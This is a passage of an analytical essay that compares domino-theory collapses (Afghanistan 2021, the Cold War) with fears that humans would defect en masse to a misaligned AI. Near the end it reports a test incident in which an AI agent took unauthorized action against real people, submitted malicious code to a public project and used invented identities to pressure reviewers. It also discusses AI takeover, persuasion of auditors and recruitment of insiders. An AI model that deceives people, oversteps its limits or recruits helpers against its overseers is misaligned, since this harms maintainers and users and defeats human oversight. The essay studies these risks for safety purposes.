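Joining the winning side played a larger part in Afghanistan, where the collapse began long before the last 11 days. According to a Washington Post report on the fall of Kabul, reprinted by the Press Herald, Taliban representatives met low-ranking officials in rural villages after the withdrawal agreement of February 2020 and offered them money to hand over their weapons. Afghan officials often called these deals cease-fires. Over the next year and a half, the talks moved up to districts and then to provincial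 capitals.

An Afghan special forces officer told the Post that some people who made deals just wanted the money. Others took the American promise to leave as an "assurance" that the Taliban would return to power and wanted a place on the winning side. The surrenders snowballed after President Biden announced on April 14, 2021, that American troops would leave without conditions.

Some Afghan politicians made deals on behalf of many followers. According to Oxford Analytica's *Afghan collapse has political, not just military cause*, one power-broker in the northeast agreed, with Iranian mediation, to help the Taliban take over his area in return for a place in the next government. His militias did not fight, and his loyalists in the security forces began to surrender. Members of his party then negotiated surrenders in the west, which let the Taliban advance through Herat province.

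The Taliban turned to the cities in early August. In Kunduz, tribal elders spent days mediating a deal that handed over the last government base. In Herat, negotiators took a single night to get the governor to resign and senior officials and hundreds of troops to surrender. An Interior Ministry officer in Kabul, ashamed that one of his superiors had given up in Herat, asked, "If he does that, what should I do?" He was like a member of Granovetter's crowd whose threshold had just been reached.

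Even people who wanted to fight could be left without support. The Press Herald article describes a special forces unit guarding a border crossing near Kandahar. Its commander ordered the unit not to fire, and the border police alongside surrendered immediately. The unit's members did not want to surrender or to fight outnumbered, so they changed into civilian clothes and fled. Taliban fighters entered Kabul without resistance on August 15.

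*Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), describes a "domino effect" in which direct attacks and negotiated surrenders brought down one district after another, while Taliban propaganda and real-time news reports weakened the will to resist. But the soldiers also had material reasons for pessimism. The United States had carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, then sharply limited them after its 2020 agreement with the Taliban. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft, which the army needed to deliver supplies. Units ran short of ammunition, food and water, and some police on the front line around Kandahar had gone six to nine months without pay.

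These shortages make it hard to separate a loss of confidence from a loss of fighting power. SIGAR thinks both mattered, along with corruption and President Ashraf Ghani's habit of replacing commanders with loyalists. The Defense Department disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions. VOA puts the size of the force at 300,000, but the true number is uncertain because the American-funded payroll system could not keep out invented names.

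### Does democracy spread to the neighbors?

Famous collapses are a poor guide to how often political change spreads, because nobody remembers the occasions when it did not. Leeson and Dean, in *The Democratic Domino Theory*, looked for a general pattern, using data on more than 130 countries from 1850 to 2000. They scored each country from −10, for complete autocracy, to +10, for complete democracy, and measured how the score changed over four-year periods. They then estimated how much of the average change among a country's bordering neighbors passed to the country itself. In simplified form:

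change in a country's score = ρ × average change among its neighbors + other influences

The share passed on, ρ, was about 11 percent. Most estimates dropped to between 1 and 5 percent once Leeson and Dean allowed for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected the whole world in the same year. A few stayed around 10 or 12 percent.

They illustrate the result with an imaginary collapse of American democracy. If the American score had fallen from 10 to 3, Iran's score in the late 1990s, Canada's would have fallen by only 0.77 points. Mexico's score, which rose by 4 points in those years, would have risen by only about 0.26 points less. The effect on Mexico is weaker because it also borders Guatemala and Belize, and each neighbor has less influence when there are several.

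At this rate, a political change fades quickly as it spreads. In a row of countries where each is affected only by the one before it, a 10-point gain in the first would lead to a gain of 1.1 points in the second, 0.12 in the third and about 0.01 in the fourth.

The average is consistent with faster spread in exceptional periods such as 1989, because most of the 150 years were much quieter. But 11 percent could also be too high, because if two neighbors respond to the same regional event, such as Soviet restraint, their scores move together even if neither affects the other. The study covers only democracy, so communism or changes of alliance could spread at a different rate.

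Brinks and Coppedge give more weight to outside influence in *Diffusion is No Illusion*. They find strong evidence that countries become more like their immediate neighbors over time. They also find that countries in the American sphere of influence became more democratic relative to others in the wave of democratization that began in the 1970s. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because a country can become more like its neighbors over decades without the sudden chain of collapses that domino theorists predicted.

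### Why most Cold War dominoes stood

The countries that Eisenhower and Johnson worried about differed in several ways from the places where collapse spread quickly.

| Case | Who had to decide | What had kept them in line | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe, 1989 | Citizens, police and party officials | Fear of Soviet troops and the local police | Weeks or months |
| South Vietnam, 1975 | Soldiers and officers | American aid and the hope of American bombing | Days |
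| Afghanistan, 2021 | Soldiers, governors and power-brokers | American airstrikes, pay and supplies | Months at first, then hours |
| Thailand and the Philippines after 1975 | Governments with their own armies | Their own forces, backed by American treaties | Years |

A soldier deciding whether to abandon his post depends directly on the soldiers next to him. If they leave, he is in more danger within the hour, and he may be killed if he is the last to go. A government depends much less on what its neighbors do. Thailand's recognition of Beijing in 1975 left the Philippine army as strong as before. Marcos could take years to bargain with both sides, and he could reverse a decision that went badly, which a soldier who has handed over his rifle usually cannot do.

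Losing a sponsor also affected these groups differently. South Vietnamese and Afghan units had relied on American air power and supplies in ongoing battles. The Philippines and Thailand lost much less in 1975, since their treaties stayed in force and neither was fighting a foreign army. Laos and Cambodia were in a position closer to South Vietnam's, because their governments were already at war and had also lost American air support.

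A government can survive for years after its sponsor's troops leave. When the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, many American officials expected the communist government they had been protecting to fall within months. It lasted until April 1992. Moscow kept sending weapons, fuel and money, which President Mohammad Najibullah used to supply his army and pay militias. The government fell a few months after the aid stopped, once an important militia commander had turned against it. Soviet aid therefore seems to have mattered more to its survival than Soviet troops.

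Hidden disaffection is harder to compare because it is easiest to find after a government has fallen. American officials in the 1960s could not rule out that an ally was much weaker than it looked, as the shah of Iran proved to be in 1979. But Iranians turned against the shah over his own conduct, and there is little sign that the fall of Saigon was a cause. Washington would have learned more about whether an ally such as Thailand was vulnerable from whether its soldiers were getting paid and whom they were willing to fight for than from events in Vietnam.

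## Do fears of mass defection to AI repeat the mistake?

Soldiers and officials in Saigon and Kabul gave way much faster than the governments in Bangkok and Manila did. A newer fear, about artificial intelligence, also concerns individuals. Some people expect that if an AI system tried to take power from humans, many humans would help it, partly because it looked likely to win.

Fears of mass defection concern a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the catastrophe researchers fear a very capable system of this kind could cause, in which people lose control over their future or die out. *Defection to AI* means knowingly choosing to help such a system against other humans. People who help only because the system deceived them are not defectors.

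| Person | Knows an AI is involved | Knows it is misaligned | Defector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer who accepts harmful code from a fake colleague | No | No | No |
| Worker whom an AI pays for one innocent-looking errand | Perhaps | No | No |
| Coup leader who thinks the AI is loyal to him | Yes | No | No |
| User who campaigns to keep a favorite chatbot | Yes | Has no reason to think so | No |
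| Engineer who helps a system he knows is seizing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI could have many human helpers without any of them defecting to it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an AI agent that plans a crime to the heist-film character who assembles a team of specialists. The agent would hire people for particular tasks and might be the only one who knows the whole plan.

A coup leader could also help a misaligned AI by mistake. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a small group could use AI to seize a country, and finds that an AI could seize power for itself in largely the same ways. A leader who turned to AI because most people would refuse to help him would have few people to check whether the AI was loyal to him.

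### Who expects people to side with an AI?

Conviction is the motive people have defended most openly. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would divide over whether to build godlike machines, and that the two camps would fight a war that killed billions. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. He meant a planned handover, so someone could agree with him and still oppose an AI that took power by force. According to Gizmodo, a paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit suggested that terrorists or "AI sympathizers" might deliberately let an AI loose by giving it the goal of preserving itself.

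Other motives come up mainly in online discussions among people interested in AI safety. Someone living under a cruel government might help an AI, hoping it would treat him better than his rulers did. Others might help because they feared what it would do to those who had opposed it. A 2010 thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk took this fear to an extreme by imagining a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. People who had confided in an AI for years might stay loyal to it as they would to a friend, whatever its goals were.

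These arguments lead to very different forecasts of how many people would side with AI. De Garis expected huge numbers of people on each side. Those who worry about attachment often have in mind a few lonely or discontented people with access to something important, whom an AI could pick out from the millions it talks to.

None of these writers seems to have compared the fear to the domino theory. The comparison is an inference, and it depends on how closely a person deciding whether to help a machine resembles a government choosing an alliance. The forecast of mass defection is easier to check as five premises:

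1. People come to expect the AI to win.
2. Many of them would sooner join it than resist it or stay out of the way.
3. They believe its promises of reward.
4. Each person who joins prompts others to join.
5. The number who join affects who wins.

### Do people expect the AI to win?

Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* (2026) reports a poll of 1,004 registered American voters. In it, 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47 percent were not very or not at all concerned. These answers are a rough guide to what people expect, because someone can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely.

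Expecting one side to win is also different from wanting to join it. In 1965, most Americans thought communists would control Southeast Asia if the United States withdrew, but hardly any of them can have wanted to join the communists.

Some people did act on such expectations, including Prince Sihanouk in Cambodia and the Afghan officials who made deals with the Taliban. But the Afghans were reacting at least as much to their protector's departure as to the Taliban's strength. People would probably be most likely to expect an AI to win after watching their own government lose control or give up, and a poll taken in calmer times cannot show what they would do then.

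### Would they join it, resist it or stay out of the way?

American leaders' biggest mistake was expecting threatened governments to side with the threatening power. Few did, and most resisted or bargained. Americans also tended to overestimate how easily others would become discouraged, as in the survey experiments on the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

Forecasts of mass defection to AI are also mostly about what other people will do. Pollsters could check for the same error by asking people whether they would help an AI against other humans, and how many of their neighbors they think would.

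Recent American polls measure more ordinary kinds of trust. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that trust in AI was low and that Americans were more concerned than excited about it. According to ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026), 15 percent of the 1,397 adults in the Quinnipiac poll would take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Using AI does not seem to remove worry about it, since 48 percent of daily users said they were worried.

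Other survey answers are friendlier to AI. Rutgers also found that 46 percent of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 percent of Europeans favored giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. But those respondents probably imagined a neutral administrator, and most people had not yet used a chatbot. People who think of AI this way might trust a misaligned AI for too long, particularly if experts disagreed about whether it was misaligned. They would be mistaken about the AI, which is different from knowingly joining an enemy.

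Research has also linked heavier use of AI to warmer views of it in some respects. In the public sample of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), people who used generative AI more were more likely to think that AI systems with experiences of their own would behave morally toward humanity, and less likely to think them more dangerous than other AI. This is a correlation, so people who already liked AI may have used it more. Among AI researchers, heavier use was linked only to more support for developers trying to build such systems.

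Some users are attached to one model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some described the change as losing a friend. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that is still several hundred thousand people. But they were asking a company to keep selling a product they liked, and nobody had told them it was dangerous.

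In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He invited a lawyer to represent it and took his claim to the press, and Google fired him. His case shows that an employee at an AI company can put what he believes to be an AI's interests ahead of his employer's instructions. But he acted openly and did not think he was acting against humanity.

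The Cold War record may be too reassuring, because the parties that resisted were mostly states with armies, and many had a superpower's support. The conditions under which Walt expects bandwagoning are weakness, a lack of allies, and a clear winner. One person facing a powerful AI would be weak and might have no ally, and if the AI had clearly won, the third condition would hold too.

Early in such a conflict, however, most people would still have police, courts, armies and other AI systems on their side, and they could go to prison for helping the misaligned AI. The comparison with an isolated individual fits much better after those institutions have failed. Even then, many people might go home and wait rather than defect. The South Vietnamese soldiers who fled in 1975 mostly went looking for their families and did not join the North. Staying home would still help the AI if its opponents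 needed those people.

People might also accept an AI's help against other people, much as India accepted Moscow's help against Pakistan and China. A government losing a war might make a deal with an AI that had escaped from a company in an enemy country. It might know that the AI had its own goals but consider the enemy army a more urgent danger.

*Misalignment or misuse?* gives another reason why someone might make that choice. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners would concentrate unparalleled power in their hands, plausibly more than any human can be trusted with. A person who expected to live under a hated rival with an obedient AI might choose to risk a disobedient one instead.

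For these reasons, humans might not all be on one side and machines on the other. Assuming that they would be resembles the error American officials made when they saw local quarrels as part of a single contest between communism and the free world. That error led the officials to expect too many defections to Moscow, but someone who expected all humans to unite against an AI could expect too few defections to it.

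### Could an AI talk them into it?

In the Cold War, neither side could hold a private conversation with every citizen of the other. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people in one-to-one conversations. The team, from universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

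The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. The most persuasive group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

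Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Persuasion also depended more on how many factual claims someone made than on whether the claims were true.

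In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered questions about their policy views five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants also made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, and the researchers detected no effect on it. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last, which matters for people who talk to the same AI every day.

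The experiments show that AI can change opinions on matters where people have little at stake. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A person deciding whether to help a hostile AI would know what it was and would have much more to lose than the participants did. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a more plausible danger, which is that a misaligned system could try to persuade the people responsible for auditing it. An auditor who wrongly concluded that a system was safe could do great harm without meaning to help it.

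### Would anyone believe its promises?

An AI could pay people for their help, as the Taliban paid some Afghan officials to hand over their weapons. People who already have the money do not need to trust the AI. But to help in return for a larger reward, such as safety or a good position after a takeover, they would have to believe that the AI would win and then keep its word.

A simplified calculation shows how the two beliefs interact. Let *w* be the chance, in a person's own estimate, that the AI wins, and let *b* be the chance that it keeps its promise if it does. Suppose the reward is worth 100 units to him and his punishment would cost him 50 if the humans won. If he cares about nothing else, he gains by joining when:

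100 × *w* × *b* > 50 × (1 − *w*)

| Chance that the AI wins | Chance of its keeping its word that would make joining worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | None is high enough |
| 50% | Above 50% |
| 80% | Above 12.5% |
| 95% | Above about 3% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a person who was almost sure of the outcome might join an AI he hardly trusted. If he also expected it to punish those who didn't join, he would need even less trust. The calculation leaves out his affection for other people, which would make him less likely to join.

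The table also leaves out a problem for the recruiter. An AI that is 95 percent certain to win has little need of one more helper, so it has little reason to reward him. Its promises would be most believable while it still needed people, when fewer of them would expect it to win. Because the AI would keep getting stronger, a helper could also reasonably worry that it would no longer have a reason to honor this year's bargain next year.

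History gives people reasons to distrust such bargains. Napoleon and Hitler turned on states that had been willing to cooperate with them. The Taliban announced a general amnesty in August 2021, and the United Nations mission in Afghanistan later counted at least 218 killings of former officials and soldiers. But Afghans had been surrendering to the Taliban for more than a year before the amnesty, so people can accept a promise from an enemy they have good reason to distrust if the alternative looks worse.

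An AI might be harder to judge than the Taliban. Even if it behaved well for years while people could switch it off, that would be little evidence of what it would do once they could not. States in the Cold War could at least learn from how Moscow had treated its other partners, but there is no record of how a victorious AI treats the people who helped it.

### Would one defection lead to another?

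Defection to an AI could spread as quickly as flight spread through South Vietnam's army if it happened publicly during a crisis. But if an AI kept its helpers secret, other people could not follow their example because they would not know about it.

Secrecy could also conceal how many people were ready to join an AI, as it conceals opposition to a dictator in Kuran's account of revolutions. The low support in current polls therefore does not completely rule out a later cascade, but the possibility of hidden support is no reason to expect one.

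An AI could try to create the appearance of a crowd, and in July 2026 one did this on a very small scale. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the internet. Most of these actions came from agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed an addition containing malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The agent argued with him under one name, then used a second account to say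 it had reviewed the change and found it useful.

Demir did not know that both accounts belonged to an AI, and he began to doubt his judgment. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change.

The case shows that invented supporters can make a careful person hesitate, which could matter in a cascade driven by what people think others are doing. Demir recovered because he could test the code himself. It would be much harder for someone to check whether half his colleagues had already gone over to an AI. Because the agent had tried to deceive the maintainer, the case is not evidence about how people respond to an open invitation.

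AISI found no evidence of real harm, and warns that the conditions were unusual because it had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

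### How many helpers would it need?

Soldiers mattered in Afghanistan because the government needed thousands of them to hold its districts. An AI that could copy itself and operate machines might need few human supporters. If so, mass defection might not change the outcome, and the AI could win even if few people defected.

A few helpers in the right places could matter much more. Cold War spies are a better comparison for this than the dominoes. American communists never came close to taking power, but Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of its design because he believed in communism. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two. In 1985, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling Moscow the names of Soviet officials who were working for the Americans. He did it mainly for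 money, and the Soviets executed at least ten of those officials.

Public alarm was poorly suited to catching spies like Fuchs. Truman set up a loyalty program in 1947 that screened millions of federal employees, most of whom had no access to important secrets. Fuchs had left Los Alamos by then and had passed several British security checks. American communism was weak, but it would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would help Moscow, since Fuchs did.

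Suppose 200 people at an AI company are able to release a dangerous system, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of agreeing to do it. If any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one is willing is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

On average, 199 of the 200 are loyal, yet the company is more likely than not to have at least one willing helper. If the release requires any two of them, the chance that at least two are willing is about 26 percent. If each person can act only with one assigned partner, the chance of a willing pair is about 0.25 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which would be wrong if the AI found an argument that persuaded many of them.

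They also assume that the AI can ask everyone without getting caught. If half the people who refuse report the approach, an AI that asks people in random order has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. If it can choose people who each have a 20 percent chance of agreeing, its chance rises to about 33 percent. So the danger from a few helpers depends heavily on how well an AI can identify them in advance. Years of private conversations might help it identify them, but the persuasion experiments did not test this.

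Misjudging loyalty could also have more lasting consequences with AI than it did in the Cold War. Countries that sided with the Soviet Union could leave later, as Egypt and the East European states did. If an AI takeover were permanent, nobody could correct a mistake about human loyalty afterward. Even a small probability of mass defection could then justify precautions, provided that they worked and their harm did not outweigh the reduction in risk.

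Precautions against mass defection would have to cover almost everyone. Governments might monitor what people say to chatbots or treat those who care about AI welfare as potential traitors, which could drive some of these people toward the disloyalty that governments feared. It takes much less effort for companies to guard against a few well-placed people who might help an AI. They can require a second person to approve dangerous actions and make it easy to report suspicious requests.
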